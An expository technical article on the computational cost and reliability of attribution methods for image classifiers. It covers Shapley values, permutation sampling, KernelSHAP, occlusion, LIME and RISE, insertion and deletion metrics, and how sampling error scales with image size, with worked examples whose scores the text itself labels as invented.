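# Sampling-based and gradient-based attribution for image classifiers: cost and reliability on large inputs

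## What an attribution is and how its cost is counted

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a number, called the class score, for each class on a fixed list, such as "sheep" or "cow". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations whose constants are learned from labelled images. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, so a class's probability can rise only because the scores of other classes fell. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw score in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Other researchers use the probability, which can give a different attribution.

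An attribution method takes an image and one output of a classifier, and gives each part of the image a score for how much it contributed to that output. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives an example in which ResNet50, a widely used classifier, assigned some probability to "cow" for a photograph of several sheep. The attribution map placed the evidence for "cow" on the one black sheep, and the researchers suspected that the training data contained few black sheep. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) notes that the output can be any class, not only the one the classifier ranks highest. A negative score marks a part of the image that lowered the output.

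A feature is the unit that receives a score, and the choice of unit determines d, the number of features. A standard input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 input values in total. If each pixel gets one score, d is 50,176. Vision transformers, the networks studied in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022), first cut the image into square patches. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels form a 14 by 14 grid, so d falls to 196 and each feature covers 768 input values. A feature can also be a superpixel, a connected group of similar pixels.

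### Coalitions and the Shapley value

Much of the vocabulary of attribution comes from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a joint payoff among players who contributed unequally. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described his solution as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. In image attribution, the players are the image's features and the payoff is the classifier's output.

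A coalition S is a set of features left visible while the rest are hidden. The network needs a number in every input position, so the hidden features are replaced with a baseline, such as black, grey, a blurred copy of the image or the dataset average. The value function v(S) is the rule that gives the model's output when only the features in S are visible. The simplest version overwrites everything outside S with the baseline and runs the network. Other versions average over many replacements drawn from real data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

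The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that lacks it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value φᵢ averages this difference over all such coalitions, with particular weights:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all d features and |S| is the number of features in S. If the features are added one at a time in a random order, the weight is the probability that the features added before i are exactly those in S.

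This formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the values to add up to v(N), the worth of the full set. Symmetry gives equal values to two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them. The null player axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the output. Additivity requires that if one value function is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. Attributions for two networks whose class scores are added together can therefore be added too. This holds for scores but not for probabilities, because softmax is not additive. Sobolev's *Shapley value* lists only three axioms because Shapley's original paper combined the null player axiom with efficiency, as Hart's *Classical Cooperative Theory II* explains.

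The theorem assumes that the empty coalition has value zero. A classifier returns some score even on an all-grey baseline image, so one subtracts that score first. Efficiency then means that the attributions sum to the output on the image minus the output on the baseline, a property known in the attribution literature as completeness.

### A worked example with three features

The example here is a photograph of a sheep in a field, divided into three features: head, body and grass. The scores for "sheep" below are invented.

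| Visible features | Class score v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| head | 5 |
| body | 3 |
| grass | 1 |
| head, body | 9 |
| head, grass | 5 |
| body, grass | 4 |
| head, body, grass | 10 |

The head adds 4 to the empty coalition, 6 to the body, 4 to the grass, and 6 to body and grass together. With d = 3, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. The head's Shapley value is therefore 4/3 + 6/6 + 4/6 + 6/3 = 5.

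The same number comes out of the six orders in which the features can enter:

| Order of entry | Head adds | Body adds | Grass adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| head, body, grass | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| head, grass, body | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| body, head, grass | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| body, grass, head | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| grass, head, body | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| grass, body, head | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 9 |

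Each row goes from the empty image to the full one, so the intermediate scores cancel and the row sums to 10 − 1 = 9. Completeness therefore holds even for a single order.

Occlusion, which takes less computation, hides one feature at a time from the full image. Here it gives 6 to the head, 5 to the body and 1 to the grass, a total of 12. This total is 3 too high because occlusion counts any amount that two features add jointly in full for both of them. In the table, the head alone adds 4 to the starting score of 1, and the body alone adds 2. Showing the head and body together adds a further 2, and showing the body and grass together adds a further 1. Added to the starting score, these four amounts reproduce all eight scores.

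The axioms forbid that, and the same decomposition shows why they allow only one answer. For the joint piece of 2, the null player axiom gives the grass nothing, while symmetry and efficiency require an equal split between head and body. Additivity then sums the pieces: 4 + 1 for the head, 2 + 1 + 0.5 for the body, and 0.5 for the grass. Any value function can be decomposed this way, though some pieces may be negative. This decomposition is the core of the uniqueness proof that Hart sketches, as do Sarpong and Commey. The axioms do not determine v, however. A different baseline would have changed the scores in the first table, and the axioms would then have given a different set of values, unique for that v.

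Eight coalitions took eight runs of the network. With d features there are 2^d coalitions, and Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit for exact computation at 20 to 25 features. Twenty features need about a million runs, and the 196 patches of a vision transformer would need about 10^59. Shapley values for an image therefore have to be estimated, usually from a random sample of coalitions.

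### Forward passes and backward passes

A forward pass runs the network once, from image to scores. A backward pass works from one chosen output back to the image and computes the output's derivative with respect to each input value, which is the rate at which the output would change if that value moved very slightly. The pass starts with the output's derivative with respect to itself, which is , by definition, 1. At each operation it multiplies by that operation's derivative, and where a value feeds several later operations, it adds their contributions.

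*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, illustrates the technique on the function y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The forward pass computes and stores the logarithm (0.693), the product (10) and the sine (−0.959), then combines them to get y = 11.652. The backward pass computes the derivative with respect to each input by adding the contributions of the terms that contain it. For x₁, the logarithm contributes 1/2 and the product 5, which gives 5.5. For x₂, the product contributes 2 and the sine term −0.284, which gives 1.716. A single backward pass computes both derivatives, and it would also be enough to compute all 150,528 derivatives for a 224 by 224 colour image.

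The time a backward pass takes hardly depends on the number of inputs. According to the survey, computing the full gradient of a single output takes less than six times as long as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times. In a benchmark on a physics formula with 50 variables, the gradient took 1.96 times as long as the formula. Estimating the same derivatives by changing the variables slightly took 28.63 times as long as the formula, and that figure grew with every variable added. The backward pass uses more memory, however, because it needs the intermediate results of the forward pass.

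The computation for a sampling method is counted in model evaluations, each a forward pass on one image. For a gradient method, it is counted in gradients, each a backward pass plus the forward pass it needs. One gradient takes about as much arithmetic as two to three evaluations, so a method that runs the model on 1,000 partly hidden copies of an image does roughly 330 to 500 times the arithmetic of a method that needs one gradient. The gap narrows somewhat when a user wants several classes explained. Each class needs its own backward pass, but a forward pass returns the scores of all classes, so the same set of hidden copies can be used for every class.

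Some studies instead measure wall-clock time per explanation, including *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026). This is how long a user waits, but it also depends on the hardware and on how many copies of the image the machine can process in parallel.

### The two families

Sampling methods run the model on many partly hidden copies of the image and compute the scores from the outputs alone, without access to the network's internals. RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, multiplies the image by random masks, records the class probability for each masked copy, and averages the masks using those probabilities as weights. A pixel therefore scores high if the probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible. LIME, an older method, hides random sets of superpixels, fits a linear model to the results, and uses the fitted coefficients as the scores. *A Good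 Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) likens such methods to input-output experiments and judges them closer to faithful attribution than pure gradients, because they measure what the model does when evidence is kept or removed.

Gradient methods compute the scores from derivatives of the output with respect to the input, which requires access to the network itself. The simplest is the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues, which uses the size of each derivative after a single backward pass. Six of the 13 methods that Nishankar and colleagues benchmarked are gradient methods. Several of those six average the gradients over altered copies of the image, some of them altered at random, but they still need derivatives as well as outputs. A derivative measures the effect of a very small change to a pixel, rather than the effect of removing it, which is what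 a marginal contribution measures. The distinction hardly matters for a linear model with a baseline of zero, where Ancona and colleagues show that the gradient multiplied by the input, occlusion and the exact Shapley value all coincide, but image classifiers are far from linear.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Comparing two attribution maps requires a measure of faithfulness, meaning how well the scores match the changes in the model's output when features are removed or added. Checking whether the map falls on the object does not measure this. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that if a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, such a check would penalise a map that correctly highlights the road. They proposed two tests that use only the model.

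The deletion test removes pixels from the image in order of decreasing attribution and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. A good map makes the curve drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Both areas lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a map ranks the four quarters of an image, and that the classifier returns these (again invented) probabilities:

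| Fraction removed or added | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Insertion | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With straight lines between the points, the area under the deletion curve is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30, and the area under the insertion curve is 0.25 × (0.30 + 0.65 + 0.85 + 0.90) = 0.675. A map with the reverse ranking would swap the two areas, provided both tests use the same baseline. The baselines often differ. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues filled deleted regions with a constant colour and began insertion from a blurred image.

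Both tests use only the order of the scores. A map that gave the head, body and grass of the earlier example 5, 3.5 and 0.5 would get the same areas as one that gave them 100, 2 and 1, although only the first map satisfies completeness. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, so areas from different papers may cover different parts of the curve. Computing the full curve for one map of a 224 by 224 image takes 50,177 model evaluations if one pixel is changed at a time.

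## How exhaustive and random sampling of coalitions works

Running the network on all 2^d coalitions of d features gives Shapley values with no sampling error, but each additional feature doubles the number of runs. The times below assume 1 millisecond per run.

| Features d | Coalitions 2^d | Time at 1 ms per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17.5 minutes |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38 trillion years |
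| 196 | 1.0 × 10^59 | 3 × 10^48 years |

Faster hardware helps little because a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more features in the same time. A better exact algorithm is also unlikely to help for value functions in general. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard. This means that no known method stays fast for every value function, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

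### Permutation sampling

The Shapley value is an average, so one can estimate it from a random sample of its terms. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea to 1960, when Mann and Shapley applied random sampling to voting games based on the US electoral college. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009) developed a general method for cooperative games in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) used sampling to explain single predictions of a classifier in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*.

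1. Draw an order of the d features at random, with all d! orders equally likely.
2. Run the network on the baseline image, in which every feature is hidden.
3. Reveal the features one at a time in that order. Run the network after each one, and record the change in output as the marginal contribution of the feature just revealed.
4. Repeat with new orders, then average the recorded changes for each feature.

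Suppose the first two orders drawn for the sheep photograph are head–body–grass and body–head–grass. The head adds 4 in the first order and 6 in the second, the body adds 4 and 2, and the grass adds 1 in both. The averages are 5, 3 and 1, while the exact values are 5, 3.5 and 0.5. Both sets sum to 9 because the changes in every order sum to 9, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

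The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples is the exact Shapley value. A coalition S's weight in the formula for feature i is the probability that the features ahead of i in a random order are exactly S. Out of d! orders, the members of S can come before i in |S|! ways and the remaining features can follow it in (d − |S| − 1)! ways. The expected change recorded for i in one random order is therefore φᵢ, and averaging over n orders does not change this expectation. A single order can still give an estimate far from the exact value. In the sheep example, none of the six orders gives the body its exact value of 3.5. The typical error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

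One order of d features takes d + 1 evaluations, one for the baseline image and one after each feature appears. Each intermediate output is used twice, as the output after one feature appears and before the next one does. Mitchell and colleagues note that this halves the number of evaluations compared with computing every marginal contribution from scratch. For the 196 patches of a vision transformer, one order takes 197 evaluations, and 100 orders take 19,700, or about 20 seconds at 1 ms each. With single pixels as features, one order takes 50,177 evaluations and yields only one marginal contribution per pixel.

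*Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies the procedure partway through a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. The players are the positions in the last convolutional layer's output grid, which is much coarser than the image. The method fills the hidden positions with the grid's average value, records the class probability, and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image. It uses no derivatives but needs access to that layer.

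### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, reached the same values through regression, with a method they called Kernel SHAP (now usually KernelSHAP). It approximates the value function with an additive model, in which each visible feature contributes a fixed amount whatever else is visible:

$$u(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i$$

No additive model can match v(S) on every coalition if features interact, so the fit has to compromise, and the compromise depends on how much each coalition's squared error counts. Lundberg and Lee proved that the best-fitting coefficients are the Shapley values if the weights are

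$$\mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

This function is the Shapley kernel. Its denominator is zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite and the model must match v exactly on both. Therefore β₀ must equal v(∅), and the other coefficients must sum to v(N) − v(∅), which is the completeness property.

In the sheep example, the kernel gives each of the six remaining coalitions the same weight, 1/3. The head alone raises the score by 4, so a head coefficient of 4 would fit that coalition perfectly. The body and grass together raise it by 3, and since the three coefficients must sum to 9, fitting that coalition perfectly would require a head coefficient of 6. Because the weights are equal, the least-squares solution is the midpoint, 5. The corresponding pairs are 2 and 5 for the body and 0 and 1 for the grass, so the fitted coefficients are 5, 3.5 and 0.5,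 which are the exact Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee offer a similar intuition for the general case, noting that a Shapley value is a difference of means and that a mean is the least-squares estimate for a set of numbers.

With more features, the kernel gives much more weight to very small and very large coalitions than to mid-sized ones, because they come closest to isolating a single feature. If one draws coalitions from 196 patches with probability proportional to the kernel, about 17% have exactly one patch visible or exactly one hidden.

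Fitting all 2^d coalitions would save nothing, so in practice the method fits a sample. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the problem out. One draws n coalitions S₁, …, Sₙ from the kernel, runs the network on each, and solves

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(v(\varnothing)+\sum_{j\in S_i}\beta_j-v(S_i)\Bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

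The kernel does not appear in this expression because the coalitions are already drawn according to it. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that drawing all coalitions with equal probability and multiplying each one's squared error by the kernel has the same target.

Covert and Lee give the solution in closed form. It requires the inverse of a d by d matrix whose entry for features j and k is the fraction of sampled coalitions that contain both. Inverting this matrix is trivial for 196 patches, but for the pixels of a standard image it would have 2.5 billion entries.

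The fit also needs enough distinct coalitions. Suppose the sample in the sheep example contained only two coalitions, the head alone and the body with the grass. The fit would set the head's score to 5 and the sum of the body and grass scores to 4, but it could not determine how to divide the 4. A body score of 4 and a grass score of 0 would fit as well as the reverse. Drawing the same two coalitions again would not help, because the body and grass would still always be visible or hidden together.

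*Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) states that, in general, the sampled coalitions must supply d − 1 linearly independent equations, because the constraint determines one of the d coefficients from the others. A repeated coalition adds no new equation. Neither does the complement of one already drawn, because under the constraint a coalition and its complement measure the same sum of coefficients, as the head alone and the body with the grass did above. Besides the evaluations of the empty and full images, the minimum is therefore 195 evaluations for 196 patches, almost the same number as for one order in permutation sampling, and 50,175 for individual pixels.

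Covert and Lee say the SHAP software can add a penalty on large coefficients. This penalty can select one of several equally good fits, but the split between body and grass would then come from the penalty, not the network.

This condition also implies that KernelSHAP is not unbiased, as Mayer and Wüthrich point out. At any sample size, the draws may leave the solution undetermined, so the estimate's average is undefined. Covert and Lee had proved that KernelSHAP is consistent, meaning that its estimates converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows, but they could not establish whether it is unbiased. In practice this matters little once the sample is large. Covert and Lee repeated the estimate 250 times for one prediction on census income data and found that nearly all the error was random scatter, with negligible bias. They also built a provably unbiased version, which calculates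 the matrix exactly from the known sampling probabilities, but its estimates scattered considerably more.

Lundberg and Lee report that KernelSHAP needs fewer evaluations than earlier Shapley sampling for similar accuracy. They describe the earlier method as drawing a separate sample for each feature, so some of KernelSHAP's advantage may come from using each evaluation to estimate every feature's attribution. Permutation sampling along a whole order also does this. Later methods keep the regression but replace the additive model or the sampling scheme. In *ShapleIG*, Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026) choose each new coalition based on the outputs so far. They tested this on problems with 8 to 101 players and designed it for cases where a single evaluation takes a lot of computation, such as retraining a model.

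### Occlusion, LIME and RISE

Three other well-known methods also hide parts of the image and record the output, but none of them estimates Shapley values with pixels as players. Applied to the eight scores of the sheep example, they give different numbers:

| Method | Quantity | Head | Body | Grass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | marginal contribution averaged over all orders | 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
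| Occlusion | drop in output when only this feature is hidden | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| LIME | coefficient of a linear fit that favours nearly complete images | 5.33 | 4 | 0.67 | 10 |
| RISE | mean output when this feature is visible | 7.25 | 6.5 | 5 | 18.75 |

The LIME row uses all eight coalitions, with a weight that halves for each hidden feature. The RISE row uses the same eight with equal probability.

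Occlusion is the oldest of the three. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus tested whether a classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature detector in the network's fifth layer responded to the text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), some later researchers filled the square with random pixel values instead of grey.

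Occluding a patch P lowers the output by v(N) − v(N∖P), the patch's marginal contribution to the rest of the image. Occlusion has no sampling error because nothing in the procedure is random, and it requires one evaluation per position plus one for the intact image. Petsiuk and colleagues used a square of 64 by 64 pixels and moved it 8 pixels at a time. If the square stays inside a 224 by 224 image, it has 21 positions in each direction, or 441 in all.

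Occlusion saves computation by testing each region in only one context, with everything else visible, so it can miss redundant evidence. In a photograph with two equally clear sheep, hiding either one leaves the other visible. The score for "sheep" barely changes, and both get attributions near zero, even though hiding both would remove all the evidence. The Shapley value would divide the credit between them because each sheep comes before the other in half of all orders.

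Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME greys out random sets of superpixels and weights the result for each altered image by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered image and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The Lasso then selects the K most useful superpixels (10 in the paper's image example), and a weighted least-squares fit gives each a coefficient. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports that the LIME software defaults to 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples, out of about 10^15 possible sets. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines the same sequence of segmentation, perturbation and regression for classifiers of document images.

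A LIME coefficient is the amount a superpixel adds in the best linear approximation to the classifier near the original image. LIME fits the same kind of regression as KernelSHAP, but with different weights and without KernelSHAP's constraints. Lundberg and Lee point out that Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's weights heuristically and that the resulting coefficients are not Shapley values, so completeness can fail. In the table, the coefficients sum to 10, but the output changed by 9.

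How far they depart depends on the weights. If the weight in the sheep example fell more steeply with each hidden feature, the coefficients would move toward the occlusion scores of 6, 5 and 1. If all eight coalitions had equal weights, the coefficients would equal the Shapley values, but only because no part of the score in this example depends on all three features jointly. The parameter σ therefore affects what LIME measures, and it has no obviously correct setting.

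Ribeiro and colleagues name two further limits. A classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a property of the whole image, which a list of present and absent superpixels cannot express. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the image, there may be no faithful linear fit, but one can measure the misfit on the sampled images and report it to the user.

RISE does without superpixels. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel λ as the expected output over random masks M, given that the mask leaves λ visible, and estimate it from N masks:

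$$S(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\bigr]\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

Here f returns the class probability, I ⊙ M is the image multiplied pixel by pixel by the mask, and E[M] is the average value of a mask. Every masked copy contributes to every pixel's score, so the method needs N evaluations regardless of the number of pixels.

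Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons not to use masks that switch each pixel on or off independently. There are 2^50,176 such masks for a standard image, and a larger space needs more samples for a good estimate. Pixel-level speckle can also change the classifier's output sharply for reasons unrelated to the content it hides. They therefore set each cell of a 7 by 7 grid to 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives only 2^49 possible grids, or about 6 × 10^14. They enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by smooth interpolation, then cut out a 224 by 224 mask at a random offset so that the cell boundaries fall in different places each time. They used 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50.

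The interpolation gives many pixels a mask value between 0 and 1, which makes them partly visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that the RISE score is exactly the mean prediction when the pixel is included, but only if one ignores this step. The coarse grid also limits the map's detail. Each cell is 32 pixels wide, so neighbouring pixels are nearly always visible or hidden together, and RISE can hardly separate their effects. The soft masks would make the map smooth even if the estimate were poor. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey, credits them with "smooth, noise-free saliency maps", but Petsiuk and colleagues show maps with background noise, which they attribute partly to using only a subset of the masks.

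A RISE score is a level of output, whereas the other three quantities in the table are changes in output. The grass gets 5 although it contributes almost nothing, and a feature with no effect at all would get 4.75, the mean score over all eight coalitions. The maps therefore do not satisfy completeness, and a positive score does not mean that a pixel supports the class. Subtracting the mean output with the feature hidden gives a change in output, which for the head is 7.25 − 2.25 = 5. If features are hidden independently, with the same probability for every feature, this subtraction never alters the ranking and so would not affect the insertion and deletion tests.

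Even after the subtraction, RISE and the Shapley value weight coalitions differently. The Shapley value gives equal total weight to every coalition size, from none of the other features visible to all of them. In RISE, about 95% of the masks leave between 18 and 31 of the 49 cells visible. RISE scores therefore describe how the classifier behaves on roughly half-hidden images, while occlusion scores describe how it behaves on nearly intact ones. This difference alone can make two maps of the same photograph disagree.

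### Working from outputs alone

Permutation sampling, KernelSHAP, occlusion, LIME and RISE use only the classifier's outputs, so a user can apply them to a commercial model whose owner keeps the weights private, as long as the service returns a usable output and the user can afford thousands of queries per image. Ribeiro and colleagues allow the output to be a yes or no for whether the classifier chose the class, instead of a probability, although each answer then carries less information.

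Sampling also works on models that are not differentiable. A random forest classifies by a vote among many decision trees, each of which compares input values with fixed thresholds. A very small change to an input almost never crosses a threshold, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere and gradient methods give no useful attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME with 5,000 samples to explain forests of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. LIME took around ten minutes per prediction for Inception, an image network that is much slower to run.

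Because these methods need only a model's outputs, they are also easy to apply to different models. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that many methods relying on a network's internals work only with certain architectures or types of layer, and need a new implementation for each. They applied RISE without modification to a photo-captioning model, using the probability of the next word given the previous words as the output. For a picture captioned "A horse and carriage on a city street", they produced separate maps for "horse" and "carriage", and another for "white", a word that was not in the caption.

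## Why sampling error grows with the number of features

The number of random orders that permutation sampling needs depends on how widely a feature's marginal contributions scatter around their average.

As d grows, each order requires more evaluations (d + 1), and the average score shrinks because the scores sum to a fixed total, v(N) − v(∅). The scatter of the marginal contributions may also shrink, but not necessarily as fast as the scores. Longer orders alone would make the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy proportional to d. If the scatter shrinks too slowly, that number grows with d².

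### How large the noise can be

Suppose the value function is 0 for the empty coalition and 1 for the full image, and that revealing a feature never lowers it. Let X be the marginal contribution of feature i in a random order, so that the average of X is the Shapley value φ. X lies between 0 and 1, and squaring such a number cannot make it larger. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=\mathbb{E}[X^2]-\phi^2\le\mathbb{E}[X]-\phi^2=\phi(1-\phi)\le\phi$$

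Averaging over m independent orders divides the variance by m, so the standard error, which is the typical size of the error, is at most √(φ/m). Dividing by φ gives the relative standard error. For a feature with the average score, φ = 1/d,

$$\frac{\text{standard error}}{\phi}\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{m\phi}}=\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

A relative error of 10% can therefore take up to 100d orders, or about 100d² evaluations.

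| Features d | Average score | Largest standard deviation of X | Orders for 10% error | Evaluations | Time at 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.020 | 0.14 | 4,900 | 245,000 | 4 minutes |
| 196 | 0.0051 | 0.071 | 19,600 | 3.9 million | 64 minutes |
| 50,176 | 0.000020 | 0.0045 | 5.0 million | 2.5 × 10^11 | 8 years |

The noise in a single marginal contribution can be √d times the score, where d is the number of features. This is 14 times the score for 196 patches and 224 times for 50,176 pixels.

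The same limit holds when the scores are unequal. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives the expected squared error of this kind of estimator, averaged over all features, as the sum of the d variances divided by dm. Each feature's variance is at most its Shapley value, and the Shapley values sum to 1, so the expected squared error is at most 1/(dm). The square root of this bound is again √(d/m) times the average score.

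Large scores take fewer orders to estimate. If a feature has a tenth of the total score, the error in its estimate falls to 10% after at most 1,000 orders, whatever d is. Sampling 1,000 orders takes a little over three minutes for a vision transformer's 196 patches, but would take 14 hours for pixels, and a single pixel rarely has a tenth of the total.

Kolpaczki and colleagues point out that finding the k most important features is a different problem from estimating every score. The ranking depends on the error in the difference between two scores. If the errors in both scores tend to go up and down together, they cancel in the difference, and the ranking can be right even though both scores are wrong. In their experiments, the methods that estimated all the scores best were not necessarily the best at finding the top k. This matters for the insertion and deletion tests, which use only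 the order of the scores.

A standard error describes a typical run and guarantees nothing about a particular one. Concentration bounds, which are standard results in probability, limit the chance of a large error. Hoeffding's inequality needs only the range r of the marginal contributions. The error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$m\ge\frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

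With r = 1, an allowed error of a tenth of the average score and a 95% probability, this comes to about 184d² orders. For 196 patches, that is 1.4 billion evaluations, or 16 days. The bound is loose because it ignores the variance, which is much smaller than the range allows. Bernstein's inequality uses both the variance and the range, and requires about 762d orders, or eight hours for 196 patches. This is still nearly eight times the time budget in the table, and the guarantee applies only to each patch separately.

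### Interactions decide the real cost

Some value functions come very close to the bound. Suppose a classifier returns 1 when any 98 or more of the 196 patches are visible, and 0 otherwise. In every order, the 98th patch to appear has a marginal contribution of 1 and all the others have 0. By symmetry, each patch's Shapley value is 1/196, and the variance of its marginal contribution is (1/d)(1 − 1/d), or 99.5% of the bound. After 100 orders, about 118 of the patches would still have an estimated score of exactly zero. The rest would have scores of 0.01 or more, when the correct value is about 0.005.

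At the other extreme, when the value function is additive, a feature makes the same marginal contribution in every order, so one order gives the exact answer. Mitchell and colleagues left linear models out of their experiments for this reason.

An intermediate case is a value function that stays at 0 at first, then climbs to 1 in equal steps as w more features appear. In a random order, each feature has probability w/d of falling within the climb, where it contributes 1/w. The relative variance of a marginal contribution is then d/w − 1, so reducing the error to 10% takes 100(d/w − 1) sampled orders.

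| Features over which the output rises | Orders for 10% error | Evaluations, 196 patches | Evaluations, 50,176 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| one (threshold) | 100(d − 1) | 3.8 million | 2.5 × 10^11 |
| a tenth of them | 900 | 177,000 | 45 million |
| half of them | 100 | 19,700 | 5.0 million |
| all of them (additive) | 1 | 197 | 50,177 |

At 1 ms per evaluation, the times in the pixel column range from eight years to 50 seconds. In the middle rows, the number of orders does not depend on d because the scatter shrinks as fast as the score. These rows describe low-dispersion games, in which a feature's marginal contributions stay within a narrow range relative to their average. Cutting the same photograph into finer pieces may well keep the rise spread over a similar share of the image. Computing time would then grow with d rather than d², and the eight-year figure would be far too high.

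Real classifiers also require more evaluations because revealing part of an image often lowers a class probability, which breaks the assumption behind the bound. The rises and falls then cancel in the Shapley value, but both add to the variance. In the worst case, the output alternates between 0 and 1 with each feature added. If the number of features is odd, the Shapley values are still 1/d, but the variance is nearly 1, and the number of evaluations needed for 10% accuracy grows with d³. Reaching that accuracy with 195 patches would take about 745 million evaluations, or nearly nine days of computation.

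The main question is therefore how far image networks depart from additivity, and researchers disagree about it. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, assume that only small groups of features interact, and cite earlier work that found hardly any larger interactions in explanations of single predictions. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, found that larger interactions do matter in neural networks. One of the methods they tested assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. Compared with permutation sampling, its squared error was about 170 times smaller on a tree-based model with 30 features, but four times larger on a vision transformer. A separate analysis of the models' outputs confirmed that interactions among five or more features were active in the neural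 networks and largely negligible in the trees.

Interactions between features cause less difficulty when they follow a known pattern. In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) explained predictions about molecules by fitting a model in which distant atoms can interact only through the atoms between them. With as few as 50 evaluations, their scores had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact Shapley values (a similarity of 1 means the two sets of scores are proportional). Nearby parts of an image also interact, but a network may combine evidence from opposite corners. Heidari and Rabusseau warn that dense long-range interactions need a larger fitted model.

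### Larger images

Raising the side of an image from 224 to 1,024 pixels multiplies the number of pixels by about 21. For a convolutional network, the arithmetic in one evaluation grows by about the same factor, so an evaluation that took 1 ms takes about 21 ms. Computing a gradient slows only by this factor. Sampling slows further because each order is longer and requires more evaluations, and it may also need more orders.

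| | 224 × 224 | 1,024 × 1,024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 50,176 | 1,048,576 | 21 times |
| One gradient | 2–3 ms | 42–63 ms | 21 times |
| One order | 50 seconds | 6 hours | 437 times |
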